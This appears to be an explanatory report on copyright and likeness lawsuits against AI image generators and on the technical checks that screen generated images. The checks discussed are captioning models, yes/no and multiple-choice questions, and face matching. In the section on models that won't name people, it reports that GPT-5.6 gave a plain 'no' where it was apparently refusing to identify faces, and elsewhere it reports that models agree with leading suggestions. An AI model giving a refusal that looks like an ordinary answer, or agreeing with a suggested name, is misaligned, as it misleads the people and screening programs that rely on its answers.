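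Users could in principle be liable too, because direct infringement doesn't require intent. This includes someone who asks for a superhero in red and gold armour and gets Iron Man without ever naming him. Kelsey Farish, another lawyer in the same article, thought it a weak argument to leave legal compliance to consumers who don't know copyright law or how a tool was trained. An output check helps such users because the service is much more able than they are to notice that the superhero belongs to Marvel.

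### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in California on 11 June 2025. They accused it of direct infringement. They also claimed secondary liability, in case the court treats Midjourney's subscribers as the infringers. Warner Bros. filed its own suit that September, and the court has since joined the two cases.

The studios described Midjourney as a virtual vending machine for unauthorised copies. According to their complaint, a simple prompt for Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting produced a high-quality, downloadable image of those characters. The other characters they named include Elsa, Shrek, Iron Man, Buzz Lightyear and Homer Simpson.

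The studios suing Midjourney also asked for more than damages. As Farella Braun + Martel's *These Aren’t the Droids You’re Looking For* explains, they want the court to make Midjourney adopt technical safeguards against generating their characters. They proposed a prompt check that rejects requests for the characters and an output check that screens the finished images. They argued that this would be easy because Midjourney already has measures against violence and nudity, and because other image and video services already protect copyrights. Such an order would matter even if courts decide that training on the films was fair use, because a developer allowed to train a model on *Shrek* could still have to stop it from generating images of the character.

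The existing measures are good evidence that Midjourney can screen its pictures, but weaker evidence that it could easily block images of the studios' characters. A nudity filter detects one kind of content, while a list of protected characters could include thousands and grow with every new film. The studios' point about other services is only an allegation, and a rival's filter may work badly.

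Midjourney replied in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, it argued that its model learns patterns and techniques, as any artist does, and creates works from scratch in response to prompts. It also said that it can't actively police tens of millions of users, including the studios, and that it relies on notices from copyright owners. It argued that the studios could have sent such notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which typically shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

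The comparison with an artist may help Midjourney defend its training, but it does little to defend the outputs. A human artist who learned to draw by watching films still needs permission to sell pictures of Shrek. Takedown notices don't work very well either, since removing one picture doesn't stop the next subscriber from generating another. The lawyers Bloomberg Law consulted disagreed about whether the Act's protection covers a company whose own model produces the material.

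### What the Supreme Court changed

In March 2026 the Supreme Court gave Midjourney a better argument when it decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. Over two years, record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringing. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable, though two objected to the majority's reasoning.

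*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that a provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its users to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by advertising its service as a tool for it, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. For decades, appeals courts had accepted a looser standard, under which a company could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

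The effect on AI cases was quick. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft gave up their claims that the companies had materially contributed to users' infringement, and Judge Stein dismissed those claims for good in August (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory claim in July. An image generator clearly has lawful uses, so the dispute is about inducement. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement of infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims of intentional promotion. Their complaint does accuse Midjourney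 of using their characters to market its service. A judge deciding this kind of motion assumes that the factual allegations are true, so the outcome may depend on how specific that accusation is.

Winning the motion would not end the case, because the claim of direct infringement would remain and *Cox* has no bearing on it. Ochoa notes that the Court also didn't decide any question about vicarious liability. The facts are quite different too, since Cox carried files that its customers had found elsewhere, whereas Midjourney's own computers generate the pictures.

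Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by 17 October, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) appeared. The most recent order it describes, from 29 September, requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with their captions, into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios can then search the data for their characters, which would help them prove copying.

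### MiniMax and its advertisements

The studios' case against MiniMax is an example of a contributory claim that can survive after *Cox*. On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

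MiniMax advertised Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, its advertisements showed generated pictures and videos of the studios' characters, and the judge treated this advertising as an affirmative step to induce infringement. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that the company allegedly sponsored tutorials on making scenes such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. If Midjourney's marketing proves to have been more restrained, the contributory claim against it will be weaker.

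For the outputs, the judge relied on samples that the studios' lawyers had generated. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026) notes that he reproduced one in his opinion, a picture of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO. Such samples show what the system can do but are less useful for proving that users infringed, since a studio can hardly infringe its own copyright. In 2025 another California court dismissed music publishers' secondary infringement claims against Anthropic for a similar reason, but let the publishers amend them. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers needed to allege more than that unidentified users might prompt the system for lyrics.

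In May the judge decided only that the case against MiniMax can go ahead. The studios still have to prove the infringement they alleged.

### Pictures that nobody publishes

A user may generate a picture of Elsa, look at it once and delete it. It isn't obvious whether that infringes.

Randall McCarthy, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, argued that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". An image of Elsa from *Frozen* may be a rough draft, and the user may remove her from the final version. Even if the user keeps her, private copying is sometimes fair use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. A picture that only one person sees also does very little damage to the market for the film.

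However, the Copyright Act lists reproduction as a right separate from public distribution and display, so making a copy can infringe even if nobody publishes it. The argument from privacy also seems fairly strong for many users but weak for the company providing the service. A child who makes a picture of Elsa for her bedroom wall isn't using it commercially, but Midjourney is paid whether or not a subscriber shows the images to anyone. According to the studios' complaint, its basic plan costs $10 a month for roughly 200 images.

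An output check runs after the picture exists on the company's computers, so on a strict reading the company has already made a copy. But withholding the picture prevents its display and delivery to the subscriber, and it would be odd for a studio to spend money suing over images that no customer received.

### Whether a filter helps a defendant

A company might worry that filtering for characters will be used against it. A filter shows that the company can inspect and block images, and the ability to control infringement is one of the two elements of vicarious liability. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit said that the music-sharing service Napster could be vicariously liable if it failed to use its ability to patrol its system. If a filter blocks one image of Elsa and later misses another, it also leaves a record that the company knew about the character.

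The argument for having a filter starts with *Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision about another file-sharing company. Ochoa explains that the Court counted the company's failure to develop filtering tools as evidence that it wanted its users to infringe, though this would not have been enough by itself. In *Cox*, the provider's use of warnings and suspensions to discourage infringement helped its defense. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a later case in which a photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court let his claims proceed, partly because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

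The argument for filtering is stronger, at least for a company like Midjourney. It already screens for nudity, so it can hardly deny that it can control what it delivers, and a character filter would add little evidence of that control. Filtering could also weaken the claim that Midjourney benefits financially from infringement, which is the other part of vicarious liability. In the *Cox* litigation, an appeals court found that a flat monthly fee wasn't a direct benefit from infringement without evidence that customers signed up in order to infringe. The studios could argue that Midjourney's subscribers do sign up for the characters. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that filters would help Midjourney's defence. She thought the company avoids them because users like recognisable characters. Blocking those characters would make it harder for the studios to argue that Midjourney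 was selling access to them.

*Cox* reduces the pressure on American services to filter, because failing to filter can't by itself make them contributorily liable. The remaining pressure comes mainly from claims of direct and vicarious infringement, and from the possibility that a court will order a filter.

### An order to filter in China

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China ruled on a complaint about a website that used another company's model to generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It found that the site had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. The site had already blocked the name "Ultraman", but related words still produced pictures of him. The court ordered the site to filter further, until ordinary prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced pictures substantially similar to him.

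That standard concerns the pictures, although the court had keyword blocking in mind. A service could meet it by checking prompts, outputs or both. The court referred to ordinary prompts, so it did not demand a perfect filter.

The court faulted the site for having no complaints channel, no warning to users about infringement and no clear labels on generated pictures. It awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and refused to order the deletion of training data because the site had not trained the model. Later that year, a court in Hangzhou held another platform liable for helping its users infringe. The users had trained small add-on models on pictures of Ultraman, and the platform let them share those models.

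### Choosing a rule

A service can't see licences or reliably judge fair use, so it needs a simpler rule. The obvious one is to withhold any recognisable depiction of a listed character, in any style. The service could take names from owners' notices, record which versions of each character are free to use, and exempt accounts with a licence on file. The rule would still stop a lot of parody, as well as fan art that an owner might have tolerated.

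Those losses are harder to justify here than with sexual images of real people. If the check misses a picture of Elsa, Disney may lose some money, but a court can order the service to compensate it, whereas money can't undo the harm of a sexual fake. A service could therefore reasonably stop close likenesses of listed characters and let doubtful cases through.

US damages rules give companies a reason to be more cautious. An owner can claim a sum for each work infringed without proving loss, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The jury in *Cox* awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. A jury can choose a higher sum when there are many infringing pictures, but there is only one award per work. A company whose check catches 99% of Elsa images but has no entry for Shrek could therefore have to pay for both films.

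## Reading the image with a captioning model

Once a service has a list of people and characters to block, a captioning model is probably the quickest way to set up a check of images against it, because engineers don't have to label training examples or collect reference photographs.

### From pixels to a name

An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model receives these numbers with an instruction, such as "Describe this image", and writes a description, one word or part of a word at a time. A program then searches the description for forbidden names and concepts.

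In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how a name formed inside one such model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used the logit lens, which translates the model's internal numbers at each layer of processing into the closest word. For part of a picture of the Korean singer Jungkook, the closest words in roughly the first 30 layers were irrelevant, such as "and" and "from". The closest word became "Jungkook" at around layer 34 and "BTS", his band, in a later layer. For part of a random squiggle, which has no name, the technique gave "legs". A captioning model can supply the right name only if its training connected that name with similar pictures. Without that connection, it may still produce some other word.

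The simplest search looks for exact strings of letters. An entry for Batman needs aliases such as "Bruce Wayne" and "the Dark Knight", and the program will wrongly flag a caption like "a bat, not Batman, hangs from a branch". A second language model can avoid that mistake because it uses the rest of the sentence. It can also apply a written rule, such as flagging people in Batman costumes but not a Batman logo on a lunchbox. But it works only from the caption, so it can't recover anything the caption left out.

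### One picture, three ways of asking

Suppose a user asks for a realistic photograph of Senator Verrick, an invented politician, at a fancy-dress party. He is wearing a Batman costume with the mask pushed up to show his face. The service's list includes both Verrick and Batman.

With the instruction "Describe this image", the model might return "A man in a black suit and cape holds a drink at a crowded party." The caption is accurate, but the search finds neither name because the instruction didn't ask for names. If the engineers add "Name any real people or fictional characters you recognise", the caption may become "A man dressed as Batman holds a drink". The check would then catch the character but still miss the senator. The new instruction also makes the model more likely to name somebody, and the name may be wrong.

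Asking "Is this Senator Verrick?" directs the model to the face, which the open caption left out. But the question supplies the name, and a model that tends to agree might answer yes for any man of about the right age. For "Is this Batman?", both yes and no are defensible because the picture shows a man in Batman's costume, so the engineers would do better to ask whether anyone is wearing a Batman costume.

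In a multiple-choice question, the engineers might offer the names of Verrick and three other senators. The model can no longer leave the name out, and no option amounts to agreeing with the question. But if the man is a plumber who resembles Verrick, all four options are wrong and the model will probably choose Verrick anyway. Adding "none of these" and "impossible to tell" lets it reject all four names or decline to identify him. If the other three senators are women, the model can pick Verrick by elimination without recognising him.

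### Missing and invented names

Shahgir and colleagues showed InternVL3.5 14B, an open vision-language model, four pictures of each of 21 celebrities and asked it who the person was. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all four pictures and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one. It got all the others wrong, including Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan and Lionel Messi.

That is 9 correct answers out of 84. In 10 of the other cases, the model's answer was that it couldn't identify the person, and in 65 it gave a wrong name. It labeled two pictures of Messi as Ronaldo. An output check built on this model would have missed Messi if he was on the list, and wrongly flagged the pictures if Ronaldo was.

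The instruction probably made the guessing worse, because it told the model to give only a name. The pictures might also have been poor likenesses, since the researchers had generated them from a photograph of each celebrity with Google's Nano Banana 2. But other models did much better on pictures made this way. In a related test with 14 celebrities, Qwen3-VL 8B recognised 10 in at least one picture, and Gemma 3 12B recognised 8. Using generated pictures also makes the result more relevant to an output check, which has to recognise people in such pictures.

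All 14 celebrities were East Asian men. The researchers chose them because, in a pilot, the models had recognised celebrities from this group more consistently than celebrities from other groups, such as African men. A service that relied on these models would therefore protect some famous people better than others.

Asking for a longer answer doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, models were shown a squiggle and had to find it among four in a second picture, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B was right 57.1% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 37.7% when it reasoned step by step first. Shahgir and colleagues think that, without a name for the shape, the models produced inaccurate descriptions that led to wrong answers. A detailed caption of an unfamiliar face or costume could go wrong in the same way.

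### Leading questions

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models agree with a suggested name. It asked "Is this [name]?" about each of 40 recognisable faces of public figures, once with the right name and once with the name of someone else of the same gender. Kimi-K3, a large open model, answered yes to 87.5% of the right names and 10% of the wrong ones. Qwen3.6-27B answered yes to 82.5% of the right names and none of the wrong ones.

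Direct questions did better here than their reputation suggests. But with only 40 faces, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The wrong names only had to match the face in gender, so a model that can tell Obama from a randomly chosen actor might still confuse Verrick with a man who looks like him.

Even a 10% rate causes trouble when the list is long. If a service asked about 40 men in turn, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes for a picture of an unlisted man would be

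1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

A direct question is more useful as a second step, after something else has suggested a name. The strength of a yes as evidence depends on how much more often the model says yes when the name is right than when it is wrong. For Kimi-K3 that ratio is 87.5 to 10, so a yes multiplies the odds that the picture shows Verrick by 8.75. If one picture in 1,000 shows him, the probability after a yes is still below 1%. If a caption has already named him, and half of such captions are right, a yes raises the probability from 50% to about 90%. The 90% figure assumes that the second answer doesn't simply repeat the caption's mistake, and that assumption is doubtful if the same model gave both.

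The wording of the question affects some models much more than others. Bao and colleagues also showed models 474 authentic images and asked whether they were real or fake, first neutrally and then after telling the model that the picture looked AI-generated and the faces looked off. Gemma 3 12B called 83.1% of the images real when asked neutrally but only 10.1% after the suggestion. For Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rose from 94.7% to 99.4%. This test concerned authenticity rather than identity, but it gives engineers good reason to try neutral and leading versions of their own questions before relying on either.

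### Choosing from a list

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, nearly all about pictures of faces. When asked to identify a celebrity from four options, the two best open models scored 68.67%, compared with 29% for random guessing. Those models are several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

The benchmark's finding about answer options has held up better. When asked to estimate people's ages, one model chose the right range 88% of the time if the wrong options were random, but only 53% if they were close to the right one. A multiple-choice check that lists Verrick with three people who look nothing like him may work well in testing but fail on a lookalike.

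### What an answer supports

The next table shows what each kind of answer can tell a service about the picture of Verrick.

| Proposition | Caption with no name | Caption that names Verrick | "Yes" to "Is this Senator Verrick?" | Verrick chosen from four senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a person | Strong support | Strong support | Some support, though the question assumes it | Some support, though the question assumes it |
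| The person resembles Verrick | Almost no evidence either way | Good support if the model rarely invents names | Good support if the model rejects wrong names | He resembles Verrick more than the other three |
| The picture was meant as Verrick | None | Weak support | Weak support | Weak support |
| Verrick consented | None | None | None | None |
| The image is unlawful | None | None | None | None |

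The user's prompt is much better evidence of what the picture was meant to show. If the user typed the senator's name, the service can be fairly sure they wanted a picture of the senator, even if the likeness is poor. If the user asked only for "a politician at a party", the resemblance may be a coincidence.

A vision-language model will usually generate an answer to a question about consent or lawfulness. For an image of a senator, the answer might be that he appears relaxed and is probably a willing participant. The image generator created his expression, so the service should ignore that answer. The caption can still supply facts that matter to a legal judgement, such as nudity or a company logo.

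### Familiar pictures

Models can also name people who aren't there. Bao and colleagues took famous images and replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one that belonged to nobody. They asked 36 models who was shown in each of the 132 pictures that passed their checks, and invited the models to say when they couldn't identify someone. Kimi-K2.6 named the original public figure 72.7% of the time, more than any other model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 68.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 38.6%.

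One picture was the 1948 photograph of Harry Truman holding up a newspaper that wrongly announced his defeat. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3 who was in the edited version, it listed Truman as the central figure. When they showed it only the face, it answered that the man wasn't Truman. When they asked whether the whole photograph was real, it correctly described the headline and the microphone, but described the man as probably a broadcaster and the picture as genuine.

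Some models were less likely to detect a manipulation when they recognised someone. Kimi-K3 detected 22% of face replacements when it had named the person whose face had been replaced, and 43.9% when it had said that someone couldn't be identified. Only 11 of the 36 models showed this pattern. Among the 24 models that recognised at least half of the images, the odds of detecting a forgery that involved people were about a third lower when the model recognised the scene.

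This problem can occur when a user uploads a well-known photograph and edits it. Suppose the user replaces a president at a podium with a local councillor who has asked the service to block her likeness. The caption may still name the president and omit the councillor, in which case the output check would wrongly detect the president and miss the councillor's blocked likeness.

People at the edge of a scene are easy to miss as well. In one test image, George Orwell stands among the photographers as Diego Maradona lifts the World Cup in 1986, 36 years after Orwell's death. A caption would naturally focus on Maradona. When the researchers asked only whether such pictures were real or fake, GPT-5.6 identified the inserted, removed or replaced person in 5.8% of the forgeries involving people, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 27.5%. The models mostly had the necessary facts, since both correctly ruled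 out the person's presence at least 80% of the time when given only a name, an event and a date in text. Bao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty was recognising the inserted face. A check that asked for a list of everyone present would probably find more of them.

Cropping out each face and asking about it separately should help. Given only the faces, Kimi-K3 accepted the original and rejected the replacement in 55 of 119 pairs. For those same 55 pairs, it labeled the full edited photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. Cropping removed the familiar scene that had led to those errors. But the model still failed on the other 64 pairs, and cropping removes context that may matter under a policy, such as what the person is doing.

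### Models that won't name people

A captioning model may leave out a name because its developer has trained it not to identify people from their faces. Woolf (2025), in *LLMs can now identify public figures in images*, gave six models a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan, and asked the models to name the two people from left to right.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Declined |
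| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described two people walking, but declined to identify them |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both names correct |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Both names correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | Both names correct, but in the wrong order |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Named Zuckerberg correctly, but mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive |

GPT-4.1 and Claude had very likely seen many pictures of Zuckerberg in training, so the fact that they didn't name him is little evidence of what they could recognise. OpenAI has restricted the identification of people in images since GPT-4V, its first widely available vision model. It tested that model on photographs of celebrities, politicians and its own employees, and found that it could make the model refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. Anthropic has likewise told developers that Claude can't be used to name people in images and will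 refuse to do so.

These policies exist for a good reason, since without them a man could photograph a stranger on a train and ask a chatbot who she was. But they also prevent an output check from getting the name it needs to protect someone.

Refusals can also make test scores misleading. GPT-4o scored 28% on the celebrity questions in FaceXBench, about the same as random guessing, but 78% on the benchmark's high-resolution face recognition task, slightly above the best open model. Narayan and colleagues counted a failure to answer as wrong, and they found that GPT-4o often declined questions about age, gender and race. They don't attribute its celebrity score to refusals, but that seems the most likely explanation.

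A refusal is most likely to mislead a screening program when it looks like an ordinary answer. Bao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026, 119 isolated faces of public figures and asked whether each face belonged to the person it showed. The model answered no for 112 of them, which the researchers interpret as a refusal to identify people. A program that accepted those answers would have let all 112 pictures through. The refusal was also inconsistent, since the model often named public figures when shown a whole photograph, including some whose faces the researchers had removed.

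Engineers can test for this by including pictures of people whom any current model should recognise, such as Obama. If the model doesn't name him, its failure to name a less famous senator isn't evidence that the senator is absent from the image. They should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, because a policy change could disable the check without producing an error message. A company that runs its own image generator can instead train a separate internal model to recognise listed people, without offering that ability to the public. Google has a separate error code for celebrities in finished images, which suggests that it does something like this.

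### Shared blind spots

A captioning model and an image generator may fail on the same people, because both learn largely from captioned pictures on the web. Thousands of captioned photographs of a president teach the generator to draw him and the captioning model to name him. Neither model will probably learn a county councillor who appears in only three photographs. This is an inference from how the models learn, and the tests described here didn't measure it. A company could test it by asking its generator to draw people of varying fame from their names alone, then comparing the quality of the likenesses with how often its captioning model names the same people in real photographs.

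If users could only type requests, a face that neither model had learned would do little harm, because the generator couldn't produce a good likeness of it. The check fails when the generator can draw someone the captioning model can't identify. For example, a generator trained more recently than the captioning model may be able to draw a politician who became famous last month. Uploaded photographs are a bigger problem. Given a photograph of the councillor, the generator can put her into any scene, while the captioning model still can't identify her and outputs "a woman at a desk".

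Adding a second captioning model helps only if it recognises people the first one misses. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of the listed people. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same people, the second model adds nothing. In the test with 14 celebrities, Qwen3-VL 8B missed four and Gemma 3 12B missed six. Both missed the singer J-Hope, the footballer Son Heung-min and the investor Masayoshi Son. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be about 1.7 people rather than three. The sample is far too small to prove that the models share blind spots, but in this test the second model helped less than it would have with independent misses.

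To check for someone no model can name, a service could store a photograph of them and ask a vision-language model whether the new picture shows the same person. Shahgir and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by asking models to match a face to one of four others. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was right 77.1% of the time for celebrities it could name, but only 41.1% for invented people. Directly comparing the model's internal numbers for the faces, instead of using its written answers, picked the right invented person 70.8% of the time. The model therefore had much of the information it needed but used it poorly when answering in words. Face matchers compare such numbers without needing a name, so they are better suited to protecting the councillor.

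## Matching a face to a particular person

A service can enforce some rules without knowing who a picture shows. To enforce the rule against realistic sexual images, for instance, it only needs to check whether a sexual image shows a person and looks like a photograph. Identifying the person is much harder and requires a different kind of detector.

### A person, a photograph, a name

The classifier that OpenAI ran on uploaded photographs in 2025 handled the two easier questions together. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 pictures of adults and children, about half of them photorealistic.

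| Label | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier missed about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people. Its precision implies that it also mistook roughly one in nine of the drawings and other unrealistic pictures in the test (about 210) for photographs.

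The classifier did better on adults than the result suggests. It gave about 206 adults the wrong label, but very few people went undetected, so it must have labelled nearly all of these adults as children. OpenAI had tuned it to do that in doubtful cases. This mistake doesn't matter for a rule that covers real people of any age.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and they describe uploads rather than generated pictures. In its September 2026 tests, OpenAI grouped fabricated depictions of real people with religious satire and other less common problems. In that group, 1.64% of test prompts produced a violating picture that the system failed to block, but we can't tell how many of those pictures showed real people.

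### How a matcher compares faces

The software rotates and resizes the face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions, then computes an embedding, which is often a list of 512 numbers. Engineers train the network that produces the embedding on photographs of many people, adjusting it until embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart.

For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

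cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. If each face had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

The best score in the gallery counts as a match only if it reaches a threshold. Engineers usually choose this threshold by running the matcher on many pairs of photographs of different people. If 0.1% of the pairs score at or above the threshold, the false match rate is 0.1%. NIST, the US standards agency, advises pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise the test would include many easy comparisons, such as a girl with an old man.

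If the councillor isn't in the gallery, some entry will still be the closest, so the matcher can only reject that entry or return a wrong name. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for police searches, where a wrong name can lead to a wrongful arrest. The problem is probably even more common for an image service, because most generated faces belong to people outside the gallery or to nobody.

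### Why a long gallery causes false matches

Suppose a user generates a picture of an invented plumber, and the service compares his face with N people. Let f be the false match rate. Each comparison has a 1 − f chance of avoiding a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them avoid one is (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

A matcher with a false match rate of 0.1% and a gallery of 1,000 people would wrongly flag about 63% of pictures of unlisted people (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

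NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula and the approximation P ≈ N × f for when f is far below 1/N. With 10,000 people in the gallery, f therefore has to be about 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million, to hold false matches to 1% of images.

| People in the gallery | f = 0.1% | f = 0.003% | f = 0.0001% (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
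| 1,000 | 63% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 2,700 | 93% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 26% | 1.0% |

The third row is about the number of celebrities in the 4chan sample. The 0.003% column uses the overall false match rate at which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each matcher's threshold before comparing error rates between groups. NIST explains that false positives come mainly from faces that really are alike and occur even in pristine images. Sharper pictures therefore won't remove most of them.

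Real comparisons aren't fully independent. A man with a common face may resemble twenty people in the gallery, while another man resembles none. This concentrates the false matches on fewer pictures, so the share of pictures with at least one will be lower than the formula predicts. But pictures of the man with the common face will be blocked repeatedly.

The risk of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery. If it contains 900 older men and 100 young women, and the false match rate is 0.1% within each group and 0.001% between them, combining the chances for the two groups gives an unlisted older man a 59% chance of a false match and an unlisted young woman a 10% chance. A gallery of politicians could therefore produce more false matches for people who look like typical politicians. NIST adds that some search algorithms adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant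 as the gallery grows, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

A higher threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more true ones. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research on why this trade-off gets harder as the gallery grows. In a larger gallery, the best-scoring strangers score higher, while the scores of true matches hardly change.

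Pangelinan and colleagues replaced the threshold with a vote. They trained ten copies of a matcher from different starting points and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. With clear photographs and a gallery of 12,926 men, the method accepted 99.9% of the men who were in the gallery and 5.7% of those who weren't. That is impressive for a gallery this large, especially since all the men were Black and the matchers couldn't rule out many entries by sex or race. But if one picture in 1,000 showed someone in the gallery, the service would still get about 57 false matches for every true one.

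The vote was much less reliable for poor images. When the researchers shrank the new faces to 14 by 14 pixels and then enlarged them to their original size, the method accepted only 27.7% of the enrolled men. A threshold set once, for good conditions, did even worse on degraded images, where recall of enrolled men fell below 2%. An output check could easily have the same trouble with a small face in the background of a generated crowd.

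### Synthetic faces that match strangers

Generated faces can match real people whom the generator never saw. Researchers who use synthetic faces to train face recognition software want to know whether a generator has copied somebody from its training data. They usually test this by finding the real photograph closest to each synthetic face and counting a leak if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) applied this test to nine synthetic face datasets with five recognisers, setting each recogniser's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1%.

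At least 99.9% of the faces in every synthetic dataset tested matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs, and someone in WebFace4M, which has 4.2 million. This happened even when the real collection played no part in training the generator or designing its identities. The researchers call these matches phantom leakage.

This is less surprising when the gallery is large. At a false match rate of 0.1%, comparing one face with 494,000 photographs of other people should produce about 494 false matches. Real people's faces can also closely resemble those of strangers. In one comparison, the faces in CASIA-WebFace resembled their closest real strangers even more than they resembled the closest synthetic faces.

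The recognisers also gave very different results. In a comparison of the synthetic dataset HyperFace with the real collection CelebA, IResNet18 put 0.3% of the synthetic faces above its threshold, while EdgeFace put 97.4% above. HyperFace's generator had trained on CelebA, so this pair isn't an example of phantom leakage. The researchers had set the thresholds for a 0.1% false match rate on a different collection of real photographs, and that rate evidently didn't carry over. CelebA contains 10,177 people, so if the comparisons were independent and the true rate were 0.1%, nearly every synthetic face should have matched somebody. IResNet18's actual rate on these faces must have been far lower. A service should therefore measure false matches on its own generated pictures, with its own gallery.

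Combining all five recognisers helped only in part. The match rate for HyperFace and CelebA was 8.8%, but every synthetic face still matched someone in the two other collections.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a score for how much a synthetic face dataset leaks real identities. It compares how close each synthetic face is to its nearest real person with how close real strangers in the same collection are to each other. A score of 50 means the synthetic faces are no closer to real people than the strangers are to each other. The dataset CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M when they compared identities rather than single images. For each supposedly synthetic person in CemiFace, five of the 55 images were copies of a real photograph. The score describes a whole dataset, so an output check couldn't use it to judge a single picture.

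A high face-match score is a good reason to have a reviewer compare the two pictures, but it doesn't establish whose face it is. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) found that nearly every synthetic face in six datasets had a match in its generator's training data, at a false match rate of 0.01%. When people looked at the highest-scoring pairs, some didn't convincingly show the same person. The researchers also set aside some images that contained no face, as well as pairs showing children, because both recognisers and human observers have difficulty telling children apart.

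### Which people a generator can draw by name

A shorter gallery produces fewer false matches, so a service might leave out people its generator can't draw from a name alone. This would make sense only for typed requests, since a user who uploads a photograph can give the generator anybody's face.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model has memorised a named person's face. The test doesn't need a photograph of that person. It prompts the model with the name to generate four pictures, computes an embedding of each face, and derives two scores from the embeddings.

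The dispersion, δ, measures how much the four faces differ from one another. If e₁ to e₄ are the embeddings and ē is their average, then

δ = (‖e₁ − ē‖² + ‖e₂ − ē‖² + ‖e₃ − ē‖² + ‖e₄ − ē‖²) / 4

A model that has learned Jodie Foster's face will draw much the same face each time, so δ will be low. The other score, centroid similarity, is the highest cosine similarity between the average face for this name and the average face for any other name. A model that hasn't learned a face for a name tends to draw a generic one based on the gender or ethnicity the name suggests, so several unfamiliar names end up with similar averages. Low values on both scores suggest memorisation.

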